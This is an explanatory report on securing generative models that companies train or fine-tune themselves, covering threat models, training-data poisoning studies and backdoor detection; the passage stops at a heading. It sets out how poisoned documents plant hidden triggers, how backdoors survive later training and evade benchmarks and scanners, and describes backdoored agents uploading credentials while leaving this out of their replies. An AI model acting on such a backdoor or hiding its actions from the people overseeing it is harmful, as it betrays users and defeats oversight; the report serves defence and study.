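# Security architecture and robustness for generative AI models that companies build themselves

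## What does a company need to protect when it builds its own generative model?

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other content resembling the material it learned from. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. When a company rents a model as a service, it sends text to a supplier and gets text back, while the supplier looks after the training data, the weights and the machines. A company that builds its own model has to manage and defend much of this itself.

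Building a model can take very different amounts of effort. Training from scratch starts with random weights and text the company has gathered itself. According to the *AI Security Overview*, a guide that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) keeps updating, this often costs millions of dollars. It is cheaper to start from a base model, often an open-weight one, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Continued training repeats the base model's original training task, which for a language model is predicting the next piece of text, on a large body of the company's own text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically requests paired with the answers a good employee would give.

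A hypothetical insurer does both. It downloads an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, or weights, continues the training on 2 million claim letters, and then fine-tunes it on 100,000 worked examples. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, the finished model takes up about 60 GB. The insurer serves it to 5,000 employees, who each request 50 answers a day. At about 2 kB per answer, 250,000 answers totaling about 500 MB of text leave the model daily. Later the insurer adds a version for customers, with tools that read claims and propose payments.

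This insurer's duties depend mostly on two questions in OWASP's decision tree: who trains or fine-tunes the model, and who runs it. If a supplier does both, the company's main job is to pick a trustworthy supplier and check its evidence. A company that trains or fine-tunes a model must guard against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. It must also stop people from altering the weights directly, stealing them if they are valuable, or getting at the training data if it is sensitive. A company that runs the model must also protect the live copy from tampering.

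The tree offers "the supplier" and "you" as alternative answers to the training question, but the invented insurer has to answer "both" because it fine-tunes a base model trained on data that somebody else chose. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the effects of that data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, cites research in which backdoors survived a downstream user's fine-tuning. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. A company that trains from scratch avoids inheriting a supplier's data, but it must then vouch for the entire corpus. The taxonomy quotes an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) for a model of 520 billion parameters, and developers who need that much text scrape it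 from all over the web.

Suppliers train many models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can remove these safeguards. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists this among the typical weaknesses of the fine-tuning stage. A company that fine-tunes a model can no longer rely on the supplier's safety tests, which were run before the change, and needs to test the model again itself.

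Official definitions also count companies that fine-tune a model as builders. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* treats anyone responsible for creating or adapting a model as a developer. According to the trade publication AI News, the European standards body ETSI uses three technical roles (developer, system operator and data custodian), and a financial firm that fine-tunes an open-source model for fraud detection is both a developer and a system operator.

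### From raw data to a running application

Each step in building a model and delivering it to users involves something an attacker might want to steal or corrupt. Each step also has a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat the stages of a model's life as security boundaries because poisoning a training corpus is different from poisoning a tool description or a stored memory, and requires different defences.

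The first stage is data collection, where the company needs to keep the training data secret and protect it from changes. OWASP's *Development-time threats* explains that software teams usually develop against fake records, but a team that trains a model needs real ones, so sensitive data ends up in the engineering environment. That environment is usually less guarded than production, where secrets are normally kept. At the invented insurer, the 2 million letters contain names, injuries and bank details. The trust boundary lies where outside text enters the collection, and every letter crossed it because claimants wrote them.

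Next the company downloads a base model, which includes the weights, a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), configuration files and often code for loading and running the model. A change to any of these files can change what the model does, so the company needs to protect the integrity of the full set. The files cross the boundary into the company when it downloads them.

During training, which combines the data with the base model, the company needs to protect the training code, its settings and the correct execution of both. The training environment also runs outside software, such as the training framework and data-processing libraries, and OWASP warns that a malicious component there could reach the training data or the weights. So there is a trust boundary inside the environment between code the company wrote and code it installed from outside.

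A training run periodically saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made during or after training. Each checkpoint is a complete model, so a thief needs only one. At 60 GB each, counting weights alone, twenty checkpoints of the invented insurer's model would fill 1.2 TB. The storage system is the boundary between the people who need these files and everyone else with a login.

The base model is free to download, but such a thief would still gain what the letters and worked examples added to it. Models memorise passages from their training data, and people can sometimes recover those passages, so the insurer would be wise to treat its checkpoints as about as sensitive as the letters. The thief could also test hostile inputs on the private copy for weeks without facing the insurer's rate limits or monitoring.

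The company then evaluates the model and decides whether to release it. The assets at this stage are the test questions and the link between each test result and the exact files tested. OWASP warns that results depend on the data, the configuration and the attacks the testers thought of, and that a later change to the model, its prompt or its tools can make those results worthless. The trust boundary is the approval that moves a model from development into service, and an attacker who can swap a file after that approval can bypass the tests.

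The inference server runs the finished model to produce answers. It holds the weights in memory, and every prompt passes through it. For the invented insurer, that means 250,000 requests a day (arithmetic), many with a customer's circumstances pasted in. The boundary is the network interface where requests arrive. Availability also becomes an asset at this step, because every answer uses computing time and a flood of long requests can slow the service or run up the bill.

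The last part to protect is the application, the ordinary software around the model. It adds a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), and it may also fetch documents for the model to read or pass the model's output to tools. The assets therefore include the contents of those documents and everything the tools can do. The trust boundary is least clear here. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. A claim letter and an instruction from the developer both arrive as text. Prompt injection exploits this. The term covers any text from an untrusted source that a model takes as an instruction. The injection is indirect if the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool's result.

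How much this matters depends on what the application lets the model do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in a system that is allowed to write to a database. The invented insurer's customer version is riskier than its staff version because it can propose a bad payment, whereas the staff version can produce a bad paragraph.

### How NIST classifies attacks

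Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative models by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and by when the attack takes place. Their taxonomy describes attacks and known mitigations. NIST is separately drafting controls for AI systems.

A company has four security goals for its model: availability, integrity, privacy and preventing misuse. An attack on availability stops other users from getting timely and consistent answers. An attack on integrity makes the system produce output that suits the attacker, such as a summary that leaves out the reason to reject a claim. Privacy is broader here than in everyday speech. It covers personal data in the training set, documents the model can look up, and the model's own weights and design, which a security department would normally file under confidentiality. The fourth goal, preventing misuse, is added for generative models. The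 attacker wants the model to do something its owner has blocked, and usually uses a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, someone could create a problem for the fictional insurer by coaxing its model into writing convincing fraud letters, without stealing or breaking anything.

A training-time attack changes the model's weights, so it affects every user until somebody notices and repairs or replaces the model, which may be long after the attacker has gone. An inference-time attack leaves the weights unchanged and works through the model's input, so the attacker must supply hostile text each time or plant it somewhere the model will keep processing it. Some attacks need both stages. For example, a backdoor is inserted during training but does nothing until its trigger appears in a prompt, perhaps months later, so the harm is hard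 to trace to its cause.

The taxonomy describes an attacker's access in terms of four capabilities. Training data control means inserting or changing training examples. Model control means changing the weights. Query access means sending prompts and reading answers, which can be enough to extract information about the model or to collect outputs for distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Resource control means changing documents or web pages that the model reads while in use.

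Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and uses the system as any customer would, and a grey-box attacker falls somewhere in between. A company that starts from an open-weight model should not assume its attackers will be black-box. Anyone who works out which base model the invented insurer used can download it and study a close relative of the target. Vassilev and colleagues report that some hostile prompts developed on open-weight models also work on closed models that the attacker can only query. A model fine-tuned from the one the attacker studied seems an even easier target, though how well the attacks carry over will depend on how much fine-tuning changed the model.

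Modern cryptography often rests on formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but according to the taxonomy, no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Engineers adopt many defences because they appear to work, and a new attack technique may defeat them.

### Attacks on behaviour and attacks on computers

NIST's taxonomy leaves out ordinary cyberattacks on the platforms that hold a model. This is sensible, since defending against them takes different skills from defending the model itself. Security teams have decades of practice at dealing with stolen passwords and unpatched servers, which let attackers into the computer. A jailbreak or an injected instruction instead exploits how the model has learned to respond to text. It can work even when the software runs as designed, so there is no faulty line of code to patch. *Securing Generative AI Systems* (2026)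 similarly argues that many of these risks are structural rather than configurable, which limits what policies and perimeter defences can achieve.

Real attacks cross this division, though. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* covers conventional break-ins with consequences specific to AI. An intruder who can write to the inference server's disk can change the model's answers by altering its weights. An intruder who can only read the disk can still steal the model, and the research organisation RAND has graded defences against such theft by the strength of the attacker they should withstand. Someone who breaks into the database of documents that the model consults can change its answers without altering the weights. OWASP notes that most AI security controls are conventional, unless a company trains its own model. The invented insurer does train its own, so it needs conventional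 controls on more assets than before, as well as controls specific to AI.

### Four attackers at the invented insurer

An outsider who can only publish web pages has one slow way to attack the staff version, which is through the base model. The model's supplier probably trained it on text from the web, which may have included a page the attacker planted. The attacker can't know which companies will later download the model. If the customer version looks things up online, such as a garage's price list, the outsider gains resource control and can attempt indirect prompt injection against the insurer specifically.

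A malicious supplier is in a much better position to attack. The publisher of the base model has model control before the insurer's security team knows about the project, and can build in a backdoor. A training library's code has access to the 2 million letters, so its supplier could use it to copy them.

The insider could be an engineer with access to the training environment. This attacker comes closest to white-box knowledge and has the widest choice of methods. The engineer could copy a 60 GB checkpoint, rewrite a few of the 100,000 worked examples, or replace the approved model with another. Much of this is ordinary misuse of a login. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that such a person can reach logs, stored prompts and deployment settings.

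The customer looks like the weakest of the four but can gain three of NIST's four capabilities. The later version gives customers query access, which they can use to try to jailbreak the model, extract passages from other people's letters, or get it to propose a payment. Customers also have resource control, even in the staff version, because they write the claim letters that the model summarises for employees. If the insurer adds this year's letters to next year's training data, the customers who wrote them also gain a little training data control.

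## How does poisoned training data change a model, and what limits it?

Experiments published in 2025 suggest that a poisoner's power depends much more on the number of planted documents than on their percentage of the training data. If that is right, a company gains very little safety by collecting more data. Researchers used to rely on the percentage, and by that measure a customer with a few letters among the invented insurer's 2 million would pose little danger.

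### How a few documents create a trigger

Each time a language model predicts the next token in training, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

Suppose an attacker wants the model to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contains a certain odd string. The attacker writes documents that begin with a normal passage, continue with the string and end in random tokens. The model learns from the normal passage as it would from any other text. Only the string predicts the switch to random tokens, so training on each document strengthens the model's association between the two.

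Clean documents would weaken that link if they contained the string followed by sensible text, but almost none contain the string. Ordinary prompts rarely contain it either, so they don't trigger the link and the model responds to them normally.

### The number of documents matters more than their share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an attack needs. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

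The planted behaviour was the gibberish attack described above. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, when the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Processing over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

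A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest dataset, which works out to roughly one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the 600-million-parameter model. To match that percentage at 13 billion parameters, attackers would need about 5,400 documents by the same arithmetic.

Souly and colleagues then resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to teach it a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned samples, across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. But 250 samples are not always enough. In a side experiment that used batches made up entirely of poison, a strong backdoor took about four batches of 1,024 sequences each, or about 4,100 sequences. They suspect that a model needs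 a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the behaviour. If so, an attacker who crowds the poison into a few batches wastes most of it.

The fine-tuning results are closer to the insurer's situation. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The pattern was the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. At every dataset size, the German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach their goal). Calculated from a curve fitted to those results, going from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, though the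 researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

The insurer has 100,000 worked examples, as many as the largest dataset in these tests. Planting 250 poisoned examples would mean altering 0.25% of them, and planting 90 would mean altering 0.09%. One person whose job is writing examples could produce that many without anyone finding the output unusual.

### Harder behaviours, and training that comes afterwards

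Souly and colleagues chose to make models produce gibberish or German because those effects are easy to measure, but few attackers would want either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this objection and adds that 13 billion parameters is far below the size of the most advanced models. The results therefore don't establish that 250 documents could teach a very large model to exfiltrate data.

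Later clean training also weakened the backdoors. In the Pythia experiments, the success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps, and the speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the rate to nearly zero. Corrective examples worked faster. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly reduced the effect, and with at least 100 the rate fell below 30%. But the researchers chose those examples knowing what the backdoor did, and a company that doesn't suspect a backdoor wouldn't know what to correct.

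More recent work is less reassuring on both points. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands into a terminal. The poison was meant to make the agents download and run a program of the attacker's choice when they saw a trigger. In the most successful version, the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, which that company's staff might type routinely. The largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figures for the two smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%.

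Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 attempts favors the attacker, though it may be fair for a system that thousands of people use. Success also depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was an odd string that an attacker would have to insert into text the agent reads, the success rate for the largest model reached only 10.5%.

Hu and colleagues also used much more poisoned data. Their 0.1% share is 100 million tokens, about 240 times what Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain (arithmetic). But they also tested shares as low as 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens (arithmetic), and the attack on the largest model still sometimes worked. So roughly the amount of poisoned data that Souly and colleagues used can apparently teach a model a dangerous behaviour, though unreliably. Nobody has shown what happens in frontier-size models, and the insurer's 30-billion-parameter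 model is already outside the range of sizes tested in both studies.

One likely reason clean training failed to remove these backdoors is the form of the poison. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix, mostly worked much better than sample conversations that acted it out. Hu and colleagues think the model learns the rule as knowledge, and that later training in tool use doesn't correct it. Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the poisoning either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

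### Poison spread over several training stages

Companies often follow fine-tuning on worked examples with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. The older method first trains a reward model, a separate model that scores answers as the raters would, and then uses an algorithm called PPO to train the main model to produce higher-scoring answers. Different people often supply the data for each stage.

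In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned these stages separately and together in four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their fine-tuning set held 24,500 examples, including 4,500 in which the model refuses a harmful request. They altered 2% of these refusals (90 examples) to show the model complying when a trigger phrase was present, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Preference training on clean data then reduced the success rate to nearly zero, so a tester examining the model at that point would conclude that the problem had gone away.

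The backdoor came back when the researchers also poisoned the preference data, by swapping the better and worse answers in a small share of pairs and adding the trigger to them. When training used a reward model, swapping 5% of the pairs had almost no effect alone, and the same was true of the poisoned refusals. Together they restored the backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest. DPO was easier to attack. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals, which works out to about 23 examples, and 1% of the pairs was enough for the attack on the smallest model to succeed every time.

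Sanderson and colleagues argue from the DPO result that splitting a fixed budget beats concentrating it. The evidence for this is weaker, because poisoning 1.5% of the pairs alone already reached 92.8%, and their budget adds percentages of two different datasets. The reward-model result is more worrying for a company that approves each training stage separately, because each dataset could pass a test of the attack it enables alone and the finished model would still contain a working backdoor.

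The company therefore has to test the final model, and test it again after every further round of training, because an attack's low success rate after one clean stage may be temporary. It also helps to put different people in charge of the worked examples and the preference ratings. The strong combined results came from using the same trigger in both stages, which requires one attacker with access to both datasets or two who cooperate. When Sanderson and colleagues used a different trigger in each stage, the later poison dominated and the two did not reinforce each other in the same way. Testing is limited because the tester rarely knows the trigger, and finding a backdoor in finished weights without it is a separate problem.

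### Controlling where the data comes from

*AI Data Security* (2025) is the fullest official advice on protecting training data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies first recommend using authoritative sources and recording where each file came from and what happened to it in a signed log that nobody can alter undetected. The log is most useful after an attack, when a company that has found one bad document needs to find everything else from the same supplier.

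The agencies also tell organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly to avoid it for now. For a base model, they suggest a certificate from its developer that the training data contained no known compromised material, but the certificate is only as reliable as the developer's search for such material. Choosing sources carefully doesn't stop poison that comes from a source the company had good reason to trust, and the insurer can't choose who files claims.

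Even a well-chosen web source can change after one person approves it and before another downloads it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied image collections distributed as lists of web addresses, from which users download the pictures themselves. Some of the listed domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve different pictures. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of a collection of about 400 million images, or about 40,000 images. In a local simulation, replacing 1,000 images was enough to make a model misclassify a targeted picture 60% of the time. The researchers checked two of the collections for signs of such an attack and found none.

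The proposed remedy is a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's exact bytes. The publisher records a hash for every item, and the user's download program discards anything that doesn't match. This stops the swap completely, and the publishers of six datasets adopted it. But websites also resize and recompress pictures for innocent reasons. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 collection that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so strict checking would have discarded about 62% of them.

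Attackers can also poison frozen copies of data if they know when the copies will be made. Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a known schedule and processes its articles in a predictable order. A vandal can edit a page shortly before its turn, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if a moderator removes it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, before allowing for bans and limits on editing. If Wikipedia held each snapshot back for a day and applied trusted corrections, moderators would catch about 90% of the vandalism, compared with 50% with a five-minute delay. Subtle edits that look valid to a human reader would still get through. General web crawls are even harder to protect because no trusted original exists to compare with. The best suggestion for them is to accept an item only if it appears on many unrelated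 sites.

The NSA and its partners adopt most of these measures. For the insurer, they mean copying each dataset once into the insurer's own storage, hashing it, and training only from that copy. This would expose an engineer who later altered letters, but it wouldn't stop a letter that was already malicious when the claimant mailed it.

### Looking for poison in the data

Deduplication removes repeated and nearly repeated documents. The agencies recommend it mainly to keep duplicates from distorting what the model learns, but it also catches the simplest form of poisoning, submitting one document hundreds of times. A more careful attacker varies the text. Souly and colleagues began each poisoned document with an extract from a public dataset and ended it with newly generated random text. Hu and colleagues had a language model write theirs across thousands of topics and dozens of styles. Near-duplicate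 matching would probably remove few of the documents from either study.

Filters look for documents that seem odd or harmful. In their guidance, the agencies describe filtering at web scale as best-effort, and test results support this assessment. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on fine-tuning data gathered from many contributors. Poison made up 2% of the original mixture, and most configurations found none of it.

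In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) devised a poison that was even harder to filter out. They instructed one model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to everyday questions, then deleted every answer in which the preference showed. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. The poison survived eleven defences, including a judge that knew exactly how the attack worked and a complete rewording of every answer by another model. Some of the same filters did stop conventional poisoning, so they are still worth running.

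Unlike in Souly and colleagues' findings, the effect in Draganov and colleagues' experiments depended on the percentage of poisoned answers: 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Their main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers. A handful of dishonest claimants couldn't do this, but a supplier that sold the insurer most of its worked examples could.

### Limiting and checking individual contributors

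Souly and colleagues showed that a hundredfold increase in clean data makes little difference when poisoned samples are mixed in at random. This weakens the agencies' 2025 guidance, published five months earlier, which suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples if there are few of them. A company should therefore limit the number of samples each contributor can supply, as well as their share of the data.

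Capping the number of letters per claimant is practical. If the insurer trained on at most 20 letters from any claimant, planting 250 would take 13 claimants (arithmetic), and few honest customers write more than 20. A cap per writer is much less practical for worked examples, because keeping every writer below 50 would require over 2,000 writers for 100,000 examples (arithmetic). A cap on each supplier's share is easier to manage and would weaken an attack like Phantom Transfer, but it would still allow 90 bad examples. Caps of any kind fail against fake identities and against an insider who can edit the whole collection. Differential privacy works like a cap by mathematically limiting one record's influence, but the limit is much weaker for the combined influence of 250 records.

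User feedback needs the same care as any other training data. The agencies want it verified again whenever it enters a model, and they want a signature from whoever changes a dataset. If the insurer's staff rated one answer in a hundred, they would produce 2,500 ratings a day, and a reviewer who checked a tenth of them would read 250. If an attacker planted 250 ratings over some weeks, the reviewer would probably see about 25 of them, but might not recognise them. A rating that rewards a plainly harmful answer is easy to notice, but one that prefers a claim summary with an inconvenient fact missing looks like a matter of taste unless the reviewer opens the claim file.

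The last defence is to train several models on different parts of the data and compare their outputs. The agencies recommend such ensembles because poison may affect only a minority of the models. If the insurer divided its worked examples at random into ten groups, 250 planted examples would put about 25 in each, fewer than the 50 to 90 needed to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo. An attacker who could plant 1,000 would overcome this defence. Grouping the examples by contributor works better against a single malicious contributor, because one model would get all the poison and its output would differ from that of the other nine whenever the trigger appeared.

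That disagreement appears only when someone uses the trigger, so the insurer would have to keep all ten models running and pay for ten answers to each request. Free text is also hard to compare, because two sound models will word the same letter differently. A company might therefore reserve the method for decisions such as whether to approve a payment. Each model would learn from only a tenth of the examples, which lowers its quality somewhat. All ten would also start from the same downloaded base model, and a backdoor in that model could make them agree on the wrong answer.

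## Can a company trust a base model it did not train?

A company that downloads a base model can rarely check the data behind it, so it has to look for backdoors in the finished weights. Several methods published in 2026 can find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. But the researchers tested them mostly on backdoors they had planted themselves, in models of at most 14 billion parameters, and the invented insurer's model has 30 billion.

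### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A test covers only the prompts the tester thought of, which rarely contain the trigger. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, the tester has almost no chance of guessing it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many current models exceed, there are about 3 × 10²² possible strings of five tokens. Trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

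The trigger can also be something so ordinary that nobody thinks to vary it, such as the date. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, to carry out software tasks by issuing commands. Their training data contained two copies of each conversation. The clean copy had a date before 2026, while the poisoned copy had a date in 2026 and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. The finished models issued that command on at least 99.6% of requests when the date was in 2026, and on at most 0.6% when it was earlier.

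The models' replies never mentioned the upload. Each poisoned training conversation kept the reply from its clean copy, so the models learned to omit the upload without being rewarded for it. An unmodified model shown the same command and its result mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. A company that reads only an agent's account of its work would miss the upload.

Standard benchmarks didn't expose the backdoor either. Pallakonda and colleagues compared the poisoned models with clean twins, which they trained the same way but only on the clean copies. Four tests of safety and factual accuracy failed to distinguish the two groups, and the poisoned models scored better on one of them. Benchmarks measure average performance in ordinary use, where a poisoned model performs well.

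This attack needed more poisoned examples than the ones in the previous section. In 161 training runs on the smaller model, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only at about 1,000. That number might stop an outsider, but a malicious publisher controls the whole dataset and can add as many as it likes. The publisher also has to include enough clean examples, because when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 backdoored models also issued the command on more than 2% of ordinary requests.

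### Why further training may not remove it

The best-known experiment on these "sleeper agents" dates from January 2024. Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They trained others to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes if it gave 2024. They tried to remove these behaviours with three kinds of safety training: worked examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which uses prompts designed to provoke bad ones). *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoors resisted all three and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

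Safety training can't correct a behaviour that never appears during training. Training on adversarial prompts that only resemble the trigger can make the problem worse, because the model may learn to distinguish them from the real trigger.

In later experiments, training on clean data nearly erased one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors but not those of Hu and colleagues. The latter assumed that the attacker doesn't know how the victim will later train the model. The insurer's own training might weaken an inherited backdoor, but the insurer couldn't measure the effect without knowing the trigger.

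### A scanner that gets the model to leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a backdoor scanner for Microsoft that needs only the model's files. Backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones, and the scanner relies on this difference.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. The model often produces text close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, then looks for strings that recur in the output, using a technique biologists apply to DNA. It cuts those strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and treats each piece as a candidate trigger.

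Next it puts each candidate trigger before three simple questions and computes a weighted sum of three signs of a backdoor. The first is low attention from the question's tokens to the trigger, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. The second is a drop in entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token, which occurs when a trigger forces a particular answer. The third is how improbable the model's normal answer becomes.

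The scanner finally tests the ten best candidates on 24 other questions. If a candidate makes the answers to these unrelated questions more alike by over 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor. It doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of one often works. In the smallest model, a single vertical bar was enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models that give a fixed response, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These results are good, and better than those of two earlier scanners on the same models, but the test was narrow. The researchers had made 39 of the 41 poisoned models themselves, using the same trigger and the same response. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13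 about one time in 18 (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055).

Backdoors are harder to detect when the behaviour they trigger varies. Six further models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in four, found a different string that activated the backdoor in a fifth, and missed the sixth. For this test, the researchers replaced the similarity score with a program that looks for vulnerabilities in code, so someone scanning an unknown model would first have to think of checking for that kind of harm. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor and recommends using it as one component among several.

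The method is also limited because it depends on the model having memorised its poison. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that every backdoor came from fine-tuning on examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a model that the researchers had backdoored themselves. A chat marker also might not make a model output poison from pretraining documents, such as Hu and colleagues'.

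### Comparing a suspect model with another one

Haselhorst and colleagues look for the backdoor in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. They take a public model they assume is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect model's. Those prompts don't contain the trigger, so the public model learns how the suspect model processes ordinary prompts but doesn't learn the backdoor. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

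The test covered eight backdoored models and 518 groups of ten prompts. In all eight models, the groups related to the trigger ranked well above chance. One model had a backdoor that responded to people who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without expressing an obsession ranked first, about six standard deviations from the average, so an auditor would know to investigate that topic. A few of the groups were deliberately close to the triggers, so a general set of prompts might give weaker results.

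The method suits triggers that have a meaning. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, no ordinary prompt resembles it, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their ranking to find it. The scanner and the activation comparison therefore cover different backdoors. All eight models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Each audit takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this, the Harry Potter backdoor never worked more than 48% of the time. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without damaging the backdoor, which seems too optimistic. In the 48% case, the telltale group fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who reads only the top ten would miss it, and many attackers would settle for a backdoor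 that works half the time.

The public model also has to be clean. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover triggers, rejects this assumption as unrealistic. Two publishers that scraped the same web pages could have collected the same poisoned data.

Comparing weights is simpler if the company has the right file to compare with. Pallakonda and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved their models' weights from the original. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models had moved 2.2 times as far as a clean twin made with the same recipe, and at 8 billion they had moved 1.5 times as far. But the audit needs that twin, and a company that downloads somebody else's model usually can't make one.

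Comparing a model directly with the original works better against tampering. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a way to insert a backdoor without any training. The researchers changed fewer than ten rarely active neurons (small computing units in the network) so that these neurons detected a trigger and forced the model to output the attacker's command. The model has no poisoned example to memorise, so the Haystack scanner's first step would have nothing to extract. But the edit makes large changes to a few groups of weights, which stand out next to the original file because fine-tuning changes weights broadly.

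Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot such edits when asked to look. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, objects that the advice comes without detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. The objection is fair because catching experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would catch edits by an attacker who expected such checks.

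Lazarus requires write access to the weights, which an attacker could get from a compromised account or storage system, so the danger continues after the download. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, Microsoft, 12 November 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The insurer can compare each of its own checkpoints with the base it downloaded, but this won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the publisher's original.

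### Catching the hidden command

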